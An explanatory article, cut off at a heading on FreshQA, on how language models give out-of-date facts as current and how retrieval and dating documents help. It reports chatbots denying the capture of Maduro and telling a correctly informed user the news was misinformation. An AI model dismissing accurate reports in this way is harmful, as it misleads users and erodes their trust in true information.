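# Out-of-date knowledge in language model answers, and whether retrieval and GraphRAG correct it

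## Why a model's knowledge falls behind the world

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, which its developer collects in advance. The collection stops at some date, so the model has no information about later events. People keep using the model for months or years, and many of their questions concern things that change, such as who holds an office, what a law requires, or which version of a program is current. The model may then give a stale answer, one that was once correct but no longer is, and present it as current. Developers and researchers have proposed several remedies, including fetching current documents and giving them to the model with the question, changing the model itself, organising the documents into a network of linked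 facts, and attaching dates to every fact.

### What the weights hold

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage of training text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments make the model more likely to reproduce statements that recur in the text. If thousands of pages describe someone as the head of an institute, the model will probably complete a sentence about who heads it with that person's name. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge.

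A model's weights don't store facts as separate records with names, dates and sources, so there is no entry to delete when an institute's director leaves. The wording of the training text seldom shows whether a fact is still current, because people write about the present in the present tense. A 2018 page that reads "the director is A" still reads that way after A has left, unless someone edits it.

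Suppose A directs an institute from 2015 to 2021, B from 2021 to 2025, and C from 2025 on. A model with a knowledge cutoff in 2024 has little or no training data from after that date. Its training data includes many pages that name A, a fair number that name B, and none that name C. If someone asks this model in December 2026 who directs the institute, it will most likely name B, which was correct two years earlier. If the user pastes in the press release about C's appointment, the model can answer correctly because the press release is now in its context, the text available to it when it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new conversation without the press release, it will probably name B again.

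### How the lag builds up

A model's knowledge cutoff falls well before its public release. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, describes the usual order of work. A developer first pre-trains the model on general text, which takes months, then trains it on more specialised material, and finally turns it into an assistant that can reason and use tools. Developers often build several releases on one pre-trained base, so a higher version number does not always mean newer knowledge. Shankar estimates that the Claude models Anthropic released from Opus 4.7 up to August 2026 all descend from a single pre-training run whose data ends around late December 2025.

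The companies publish cutoffs for many of their models. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of the models it lists as the latest: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* lists cutoff and release dates side by side for 20 models and links each model to its company's documents. The table counts whole months from the end of the stated period.

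| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag at release | Lag on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1 month | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months | 8 months |
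| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 22 months |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | August 2024 | 5 April 2025 | 7 months | 27 months |

GPT-6 Astra was therefore four months behind at release and is now seven months behind. The lag keeps growing for as long as a model stays in service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a June 2026 cutoff and has committed not to retire it before 1 September 2027, when its knowledge will be fourteen months old. Of the models in the table, Llama 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have cutoffs that exclude most or all of 2025, so they could easily miss C's appointment.

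In September 2026, Jozefiak found a published cutoff for only ten of the 20 models. At least eleven had one, because Google had listed a date for Gemini 3.8 Flash in its model card, the summary document a developer publishes with a model.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) shows that a single cutoff date can be too simple. It lists the cutoff as March 2026, with a warning that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. In those domains, the lag on release day was 19 months, not the five months implied by the March 2026 cutoff. The date up to which a model actually knows a subject is its effective cutoff for that subject.

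Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it without seeing the training data. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it equals exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after the tokens before it. A text that closely resembles the training data gets a low value. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged the perplexity of each month's versions, after dropping the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

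For three early open models trained on a dataset called the Pile, the lowest month was March 2020, the same month as the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For the open model RedPajama, the lowest month was in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this in the training data. Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain a good deal of old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years before. The software that should have removed duplicates also missed many of these copies because they differed in small ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data dated from before 2023. The Pile escaped the problem because its makers deliberately included their March 2020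 copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

The same method matched the stated cutoff much better on newspaper articles. Perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ended. A newspaper adds new articles without changing the old ones, whereas an encyclopedia page is revised while outdated copies of it survive elsewhere. The institute's "About us" page is revised in the same way. If enough copies from before 2021 are in the data, a model with a 2024 cutoff may still name A, who left three years before its training data ends.

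Perplexity can only be calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which companies with closed models mostly withhold. It also shows which version of a page a model finds most familiar, which is only indirect evidence of what the model will answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models questions instead. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, about seven for each week. One is about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. Each model under test had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and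 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

An algorithm searches the scores, in date order, for points where the average drops. It tries different ways of cutting the series into segments and picks the one that minimizes the scatter of scores within segments plus a fixed penalty for each extra cut. The penalty keeps it from marking every bad week as a break.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks that Pęzik and colleagues found |
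|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

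Some developers' stated cutoffs match the test results. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, and its score then dropped at its stated cutoff. But the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped ten months before its stated cutoff. It declined only 32 per cent of questions about events after that point, compared with 95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Refusals complicate the measurement, because a model that has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date scores the same as one that doesn't know the answers.

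Claude Sonnet 4 has two breaks, with an average score of 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double breaks may reflect separate stages of training, with a thorough pass up to the first date and a lighter one up to the second. However, 12 of their 35 models, from nine companies, have their first break in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month, so a common cause seems more probable, perhaps harder questions from that point on or a change in the web text they all collect. The later breaks vary by model, so they are better evidence of when each model's training data ends.

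The third column is the least trustworthy. The cutoff in GPT-OSS-120B's own answer, September 2021, is the date OpenAI published for the much older GPT-3.5. A great deal of web text has repeated that date since, and the model probably picked it up from a statement about GPT-3.5.

### Why the last months are thin

Even when a stated cutoff is accurate, the training data covers the months just before it poorly, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. B became director in 2021, and by 2024 three years of annual reports, interviews and conference programmes had named B. If the institute had instead changed directors two months before the cutoff, the data would contain one press release and a few news items about the new director, alongside years of pages naming the predecessor, and the model could easily give the older name.

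A model's knowledge can become less reliable months before its training data ends. The training data of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which compares several models, lists Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff as February 2025, five months earlier. Anthropic defines this cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Fable 5.1, the company gives June 2026 for both dates.

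Shankar's tests cast some doubt on stated cutoffs that coincide. He gave each model an eight-option multiple-choice quiz about events on particular days and plotted the errors against time. GPT-5.4's errors rose gradually, which he attributes partly to the scarcity of recent events in the training data and partly to lucky guesses about the near future. He therefore takes the midpoint of the rise as the cutoff, which for GPT-5.4 matched OpenAI's published date. Anthropic states May 2026 for both of Claude Opus 5's cutoffs, but the model did no better on recent events than models with a January 2026 cutoff, and a test on versions of programming packages gave the same result. These are estimates, and Shankar had no inside information to check them against. If he is right, Opus 5 was about half a year behind when it came out, whereas the stated dates imply less than two months.

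### What the date does

A model has no clock, and its weights don't change while it is in service, so if nothing in the context gives the date, the model can only produce one that its training makes probable. Shankar asked models what the date was, and their answers followed his estimates of their training cutoffs fairly closely, which means they placed the present near the end of their training data. Such a model would name B as the director, with nothing to indicate that the answer might be out of date.

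Companies deal with this by putting the date in the system prompt, the text a service's operator places before the user's words. OpenAI adds the date automatically, even to requests from outside developers' programs. A model that has the date and a roughly correct idea of its own cutoff can work out that two years have passed, warn that the institute may have a new director, or run a search if it has a search tool. If its idea of the cutoff is wrong, as with GPT-OSS-120B, it will also miscalculate how much time has passed. The date alone may lead the model to doubt B, but it doesn't supply the facts needed to reach C.

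Operators can also put the missing facts in the prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic says that it suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the passage, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice" because they happened after its training data ended. A sentence about C's appointment would likewise let the model answer the question about the institute, but the operator would have to anticipate that question.

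## What goes wrong when old facts are given as current

The model with a 2024 cutoff may wrongly name B or A when asked who directs the institute, or it may name D, who has never run it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) classifies such errors and reports how often six models made them.

### Four classes of error

The researchers treat a fact as an entity and a relation, such as "the institute" and "director", with a dated list of everyone who has held the position. A fact has drifted for a particular model if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Drift depends on the model's cutoff, not on its answer.

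A fact about who holds a position has drifted if the holder has changed since the cutoff. In that case, an obsolete-current answer names the holder at the cutoff, a stale recall names someone who left before the cutoff, and a confabulation names someone not on the list of holders. If the fact has not drifted, an answer that names a past holder is an anachronism. For a question asked in December 2026, answers naming the institute's directors fall into these categories as follows.

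| Answer | Model with a 2024 cutoff | Model with a June 2026 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| C | Correct, but not from training data | Correct |
| B | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| A | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| D | Confabulation | Invented, but outside the four classes |

The training cutoff alone can explain an obsolete-current answer, because the model learned the institute's director correctly and the director later changed. In a stale recall, the model's information was already out of date at the cutoff, perhaps because of the old web copies that Cheng and colleagues found in training data. The cutoff doesn't explain an anachronism at all.

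The test has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026 in which one holder kept the position throughout. The six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion weights. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers on drifted facts that name an old holder.

| Model | Cutoff | Anachronism | Stale recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation | Share naming an old holder |
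|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sept 2022 | 130 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | Sept 2023 | 279 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 335 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 252 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 545 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 362 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 27% |

Across the six models, 454 answers were stale recalls and 396 were obsolete-current, so when a model named an old holder for a drifted fact, that person had more often than not left before the cutoff. There were 1,903 anachronisms, more than both classes combined, but some of these answered questions about past years, where a model can name a holder from the wrong period without giving an old fact as current.

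The rates are weak evidence about larger models. In all six models, the largest group of answers, at 46 to 76 per cent, is wrong answers on facts that had not drifted. Elbadry and colleagues do not analyse this group separately. Models this small don't know most of the chairs and coaches in the test. The confabulation counts are also upper limits, since Wikidata's lists have gaps and the matching program can miss a name in an unusual form.

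### Why a stale answer is harder to notice

A user who suspects an answer is wrong can look it up. A search for D and the institute returns nothing, so the user can see that the answer was invented. A search for B returns annual reports, interviews and an outdated staff page, all genuine, and the user may well stop there. To catch the error, the user has to find a document written after the change, but has little reason to look for one.

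Automatic checks do little better, because most of them rely on signs that the model is unsure. One common sign is high entropy, which means the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens instead of strongly favouring one. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy, they missed 55 per cent of the stale recalls. The model was more confident in 31 per cent of the stale recalls than in its median correct answer. Another check is to ask the same question several times and look for disagreement, but a model that has learned an old name well tends to repeat it every time.

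The researchers then trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum, on each model's hidden states (the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output) to predict whether a fact had drifted. They tested it on facts not seen in training, and only on questions about years after the cutoff, so that the year in the question would be less of a clue. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen drifted case above a randomly chosen undrifted one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

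The drift classifier reached 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model, while methods based on confidence, correctness or consistency averaged 0.49 to 0.56. This test counts obsolete-current answers as drifted, but the comparisons between single classes focus on stale recall. A separate classifier distinguished stale recalls from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. In all six models, the drift classifier's average score was positive for stale recalls and negative for anachronisms, so it was not merely reacting to an old name.

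A model's internal state can indicate a change that happened after its training data ended, partly because some positions change hands more often than others. The researchers tested this explanation with a formula that uses no model, s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ)), where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff τ, and t is the year in the question. The institute changed directors once between 2015 and 2024, so ρ is about 0.11, and the formula gives a 20 per cent chance of drift for a question about 2026. On facts with at least one earlier change, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 and the classifier reached 0.91, so the classifier uses more than the rate of change.

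In a simulation, the researchers looked up only the 20 per cent of questions with the highest scores. This caught 63 per cent of the outdated facts when the classifier did the scoring, 49 per cent with the formula and 45 per cent with entropy. The classifier requires access to a model's hidden states, which most users of commercial assistants don't have, while the formula requires only a history of the fact.

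### Denial of recent events

Denial is a separate failure, in which the model rejects a current fact that the user already has. Someone might ask the 2024 model to draft a letter congratulating C, and the model might reply that B is the director and that any report otherwise is wrong.

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, *WIRED* asked several AI assistants about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that claims otherwise probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. This reply gave an out-of-date fact as current and also told a correctly informed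 user that the news was false. The Tow Center argues that such replies may persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

This version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024. Its training data included years of text with Maduro in office and nothing about the raid, which likely caused the denial. A sensible reply would have been that the event might have happened after its training data ended.

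*WIRED* called the answers "expected behavior" for models with a cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed, because both ChatGPT and Perplexity can search the web. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The model is unlikely to have changed in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which the Tow Center takes to mean that the system used less computing power to answer it.

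In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that Claude and Google's assistant gave the right answer on the day. He tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading of the failure, found it apparently fixed, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand. An outsider can't tell whether it was patched or whether it searches only some of the time. Either way, the denial came from a model answering without search, which is a different problem from the errors assistants make when they do search.

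### Medicine, law and software

Medical bodies revise their advice as evidence accumulates and publish each version with a date, so researchers can compare a model's answer with both the old advice and the new. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane is an organisation that pools the studies on a medical question and publishes a conclusion. For 512 questions, the verdict had changed in a later review. In 2011, for example, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019, it had concluded that they may.

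The researchers asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents. Between 32 and 41 per cent of the answers matched the outdated verdict. A blind guess among three verdicts would match it a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, but by less than five points out of 100, and Llama 3.3 scored seven points higher against the new ones.

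The full set of questions gives better evidence. Average scores were lower on reviews published after 2016 than on those from any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023. One of the models, OLMo 2, has a public training corpus, in which the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of recent ones.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates stale answers from other errors. It uses 721 multiple-choice questions based on old and new versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors found in neither version, and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current advice 71 per cent of the time, the outdated advice 15 per cent, and the two distractors combined 3 per cent. Most of its wrong choices were therefore stale, whereas random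 errors would have fallen on the distractors twice as often as on the outdated advice. Smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B picked the distractors nearly as often as the outdated advice, which suggests that they often didn't know either version.

Accuracy fell steadily from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. If so, the shortage of training text that affects the last months before a cutoff would extend back many years.

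The models also did badly when asked what an older guideline had recommended. Even when the question gave the guideline's year, their accuracy was only 25 to 54 per cent of what they achieved on the current version. The models have evidently learned both versions to some degree but often fail to attach the right date to each, as if the institute's model named B when asked who was director in 2018. Even when given the revised guideline, GPT-5.6 Sol fully applied only 78 per cent of the changes, though it recognised 98 per cent, according to Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*.

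In law, an out-of-date fact can take the form of an overruled precedent, a decision that a later court has said judges should no longer follow. A lawyer who relies on one may lose the argument. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name the case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 per cent correctly and GPT-5 71 per cent. GPT-5 was correct on 82 per cent of rulings since 1954 but only 35 per cent of those before 1882.

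Asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 was right 75 per cent of the time. In 55 cases, it wrongly answered that the precedent still stood, even though the overruling opinion was in its context. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42 per cent of the time, but when it was wrong it mostly answered "unknown", which is a safer mistake for a lawyer. The study shows that a model can miss a change stated in a document it has been given. It tested only reading, so it doesn't measure how often a model working from its weights alone cites an overruled case.

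When the maintainers of a programming library replace a function, a model may keep using the old one, which appears in years of tutorials and forum posts. If the maintainers have removed the function, the program fails and the programmer soon finds out. If they have only deprecated it, meaning that they advise against it and plan to remove it, the code still runs, and the programmer may not notice the problem until an upgrade breaks the code.

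Shankar's test on programming package versions, which put Claude Opus 5 months behind its stated cutoff, shows that even a new model can lack the latest interfaces. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) covers 317 reversals of official guidance in software, medicine, law and online platform rules, 60 of them software changes. Its main finding is that an outdated document can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it gets right without the document.

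### General facts

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on who held which position when, using Wikidata records of countries, companies, athletes and organisations. The best model, GPT-4o, correctly answered 72 per cent of questions that named a single day and 76 per cent of those that named a whole period. The questions ask about past dates, so these scores measure how well models recall dated facts, not how often they present an old fact as current.

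When the question named a period, models averaged 80 out of 100 on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on organisations. Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences between subjects to how much dated information is publicly available. An institute's director falls under organisations, so people asking about small organisations should expect more errors than people asking about presidents.

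Another part of the test used questions about a date in 2050, for which the only acceptable answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99 per cent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 68 per cent, and Llama 3 8B 2 per cent. A model that names a present-day office-holder for 2050 is treating its stored fact as permanent, and for the same reason it would name B in 2026 without a warning.

### Answer keys also go out of date

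All these studies compare a model's answer with a list of correct answers. If the list is old, a model with current knowledge loses marks. SelfAware, a test from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that gives the current answer, India, gets no credit. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is in five widely used tests of factual accuracy. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and put the questions to eight models released in 2023 and 2024.

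They defined three measures, where y is the answer in the key, y* is the current answer, and ŷ is the model's answer. Each measure is a share of the time-sensitive questions only.

- The dataset drift score is the share of questions where y ≠ y*, so the key is out of date.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share where ŷ = y* but ŷ ≠ y, so the model is right and the key marks it wrong.
- The temporal alignment gap is the share where ŷ = y* minus the share where ŷ = y. A negative gap means that the model agrees more with the old key than with the present.

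| Test | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

The BoolQ drift score can't be right, because at most 39 per cent of the answers to its time-sensitive questions can be out of date. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.8 per cent of those questions, including 17.1 per cent where it didn't match the answer key. It therefore matched both on 60.7 per cent, which is possible only where the key is still correct. The published drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions also equal, to two decimals, the shares of current answers that Qwen 2.5 14B gave on those tests, so the wrong column may have been copied.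 On the other three tests, the estimated outdated share is between 28 and 37 per cent. Some of that is probably search error, since human checkers found that the web search had returned the right answer in about 90 per cent of a sample.

Most questions in these tests have answers that don't change, so the effect on a model's total score is modest. Multiplying the misleading rate by the share of time-sensitive questions gives a loss of at most about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA and less than half a point on TriviaQA. But the loss varies by model. GPT-4o mini had the most current answers on all five tests and also the highest misleading rate on four of them, so an outdated answer key can narrow or reverse the gap between a current model and a stale one.

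Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage to answer from, both with and without the passages. Without them, four models had a positive alignment gap, including GPT-4o mini at 4.4 points. With them, all eight gaps were negative, and GPT-4o mini's fell to −14.9. Llama 2's gap hardly changed, while the other seven models shifted towards the old answers. BoolQ is designed to test reading, so a model that follows the passage is doing the task as intended. But if a user asks whether B is still the director and the system gives the model a page from 2022, the model will likewise answer from that page.

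## The view that retrieval supplies the missing fact

Supporters of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) think a model gives an out-of-date answer because the current fact is missing from its training data, and that one sentence about C in its context is usually enough to supply it. So they leave the weights alone, keep current documents in a separate store, and have a program look up the relevant ones each time someone asks a question.

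Speed is a large part of the appeal. A developer needs months to train a new model, but the institute's web editor can replace a staff page in a minute, and answers can draw on the new page as soon as the system has indexed it. People can also read and edit the store, as Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) stressed in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Because the system knows which page it fetched, it can link to C's press release for the user to check. An answer from the weights has no such link, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) names costly updates and untraceable sources as the weaknesses that retrieval addresses.

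*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured the gain from search on facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's lightest GPT-5.6 model, answered 23 per cent of open questions correctly from its weights and 94 per cent with its own web search. Six open-weight set-ups reached 86 to 95 per cent when given the same saved search results. The scores with search leave out questions that a model declined to answer, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

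### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, because a short passage is easier to match to a question than a long report and takes up less of the model's context. Lewis and colleagues cut each Wikipedia article into pieces of 100 words, producing 21 million chunks. A cut can separate a fact from its date, as when the heading "Appointments, 2025" ends one chunk and "C succeeds B as director" opens the next.

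The program then builds an index, which supports one or both of two ways of scoring a chunk d against a question q. Keyword scoring counts shared words, and its standard formula is BM25:

BM25(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − nₜ + 0.5) / (nₜ + 0.5) )

The sum runs over the words t in the question. f(t,d) is the number of times t occurs in the chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length, L is the average chunk length, N is the number of chunks, and nₜ is the number of chunks that contain t. Rare words count for more, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The constants k₁ and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

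The other way uses embeddings. A neural network turns each chunk into a list of numbers in advance, and turns the question into another list when it arrives. The system compares the two by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = Σᵢ qᵢdᵢ / ( √Σᵢ qᵢ² · √Σᵢ dᵢ² )

Embeddings can match "Who runs the institute?" to a page that only uses the word "director". BM25 can't do this, but it is good at matching exact names. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, fell from 44.0 to 31.8 per cent. On a fact-checking task full of names, BM25 did slightly better. Many systems therefore run both and merge the results.

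Suppose the institute's index holds 1,000 chunks of 100 words each. "Director" appears in 40 of them and "institute" in 300. Someone asks, "Who is the director of the institute?" After the system drops the common words, IDF is 3.21 for "director" and 1.20 for "institute". A chunk of average length that contains each word once scores 3.21 + 1.20 = 4.41. Each embedding here has three invented numbers instead of the usual hundreds: (3, 2, 0) for the question, (3, 2, 1) for B's press release and (3, 2, 1.2) for C's. The other scores in the table are also invented.

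| Chunk | BM25 | Cosine | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 press release: "B became director in 2021" | 4.41 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 2025 press release: "C became director in 2025" | 4.41 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2023 annual report, which names B and uses "director" twice | 5.61 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Canteen opening hours | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The two press releases differ only in a name and a year, and the question contains neither, so BM25 can't separate them. Their embedding scores are nearly equal, and B's happens to be higher. Adding "in 2026" to the question wouldn't help, because neither release mentions 2026. These scores measure how closely a chunk matches the question's topic, and a superseded announcement matches it as well as a current one.

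The last column comes from a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question and one chunk together and rates how well the chunk answers it. It usually rates only the best few dozen chunks from the earlier steps. It easily filters out the canteen chunk, but it rates each chunk separately, so C's release does not lower the rating of B's.

A system can also rank documents partly by age. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) added a Gaussian decay to BM25, which lowers the scores of older documents. One common form multiplies the score by exp(−a²/2σ²), where a is the document's age in years and σ sets how fast the penalty grows. With σ = 2, the score of C's release, which is about one year old, drops from 4.41 to 3.89, while the score of B's, which is five years old, drops to 0.19. The same penalty would push the institute's founding charter far down the ranking, because it is old, even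 though it is still correct.

The system then builds a prompt from the question and the best chunks, ideally with the source and date of each. It often tells the model to rely on the chunks alone, as in *RAG or Learning?* (2026). If the institute's system passes on only the top chunk, the model receives a page naming B, whichever column is used for ranking. If it passes on three, the model also receives C's release and can compare the years. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, as usual, with the chunks making some names more probable than others.

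### Swapping the index

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, were among the first to make retrieval part of a model's pre-training. The program hid words in a sentence, fetched passages from Wikipedia, and had the model fill in the gaps. It also trained the retriever. A passage z gained score if it raised the probability of the right word above the average over all passages, in proportion to

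r(z) = [ p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1 ] · p(z|x)

where x is the sentence with gaps and y is the hidden text. The resulting model answered 40.4 per cent of the Natural Questions set correctly, against 34.5 per cent for T5, a model without retrieval that was more than thirty times larger.

Guu and colleagues then replaced the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from January 2020 without changing the model's weights. They asked the model for the missing name in "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver", a company whose Wikipedia page dates from 2019. The model failed with the old copy, but its first choice with the new one was the correct name, "Lawrence". With both copies, however, it named Thatcher as prime minister of the United Kingdom, nearly thirty years after she had left office. Guu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised her name because Wikipedia mentions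 it so often.

Lewis and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment a few months later. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date.

| Index | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
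| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The same weights gave mostly 2016 answers with one index and mostly 2018 answers with the other, which is good evidence that the documents controlled the output. The test was favourable to retrieval, though, because each index held one copy of Wikipedia from one date and so never contained both an old and a new version of the same page. The institute's store is a harder case because it contains both press releases, and tests with old documents left in the index show how much difficulty this adds.

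The original design would handle the two releases badly. Its main formula treats each passage separately and adds up the results:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, z a passage and yᵢ the i-th token of the answer. Suppose the retriever gives each release a probability of 0.5, and the model names the person in the release 90 per cent of the time. When given C's release, it names B 8 per cent of the time because its weights favour B, but it never names C when given B's. B's probability is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.49, and C's is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The model never receives both releases together, so it can't compare their dates, 2021 and 2025. Later systems mostly put all the passages into one prompt, which makes the comparison possible.

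By 2022, two more systems had strengthened the case for retrieval. RETRO, which used a very large external text store, matched larger models that relied on their weights. The Atlas paper showed that the system's documents could be updated without changing the model.

### FreshQA and FreshPrompt

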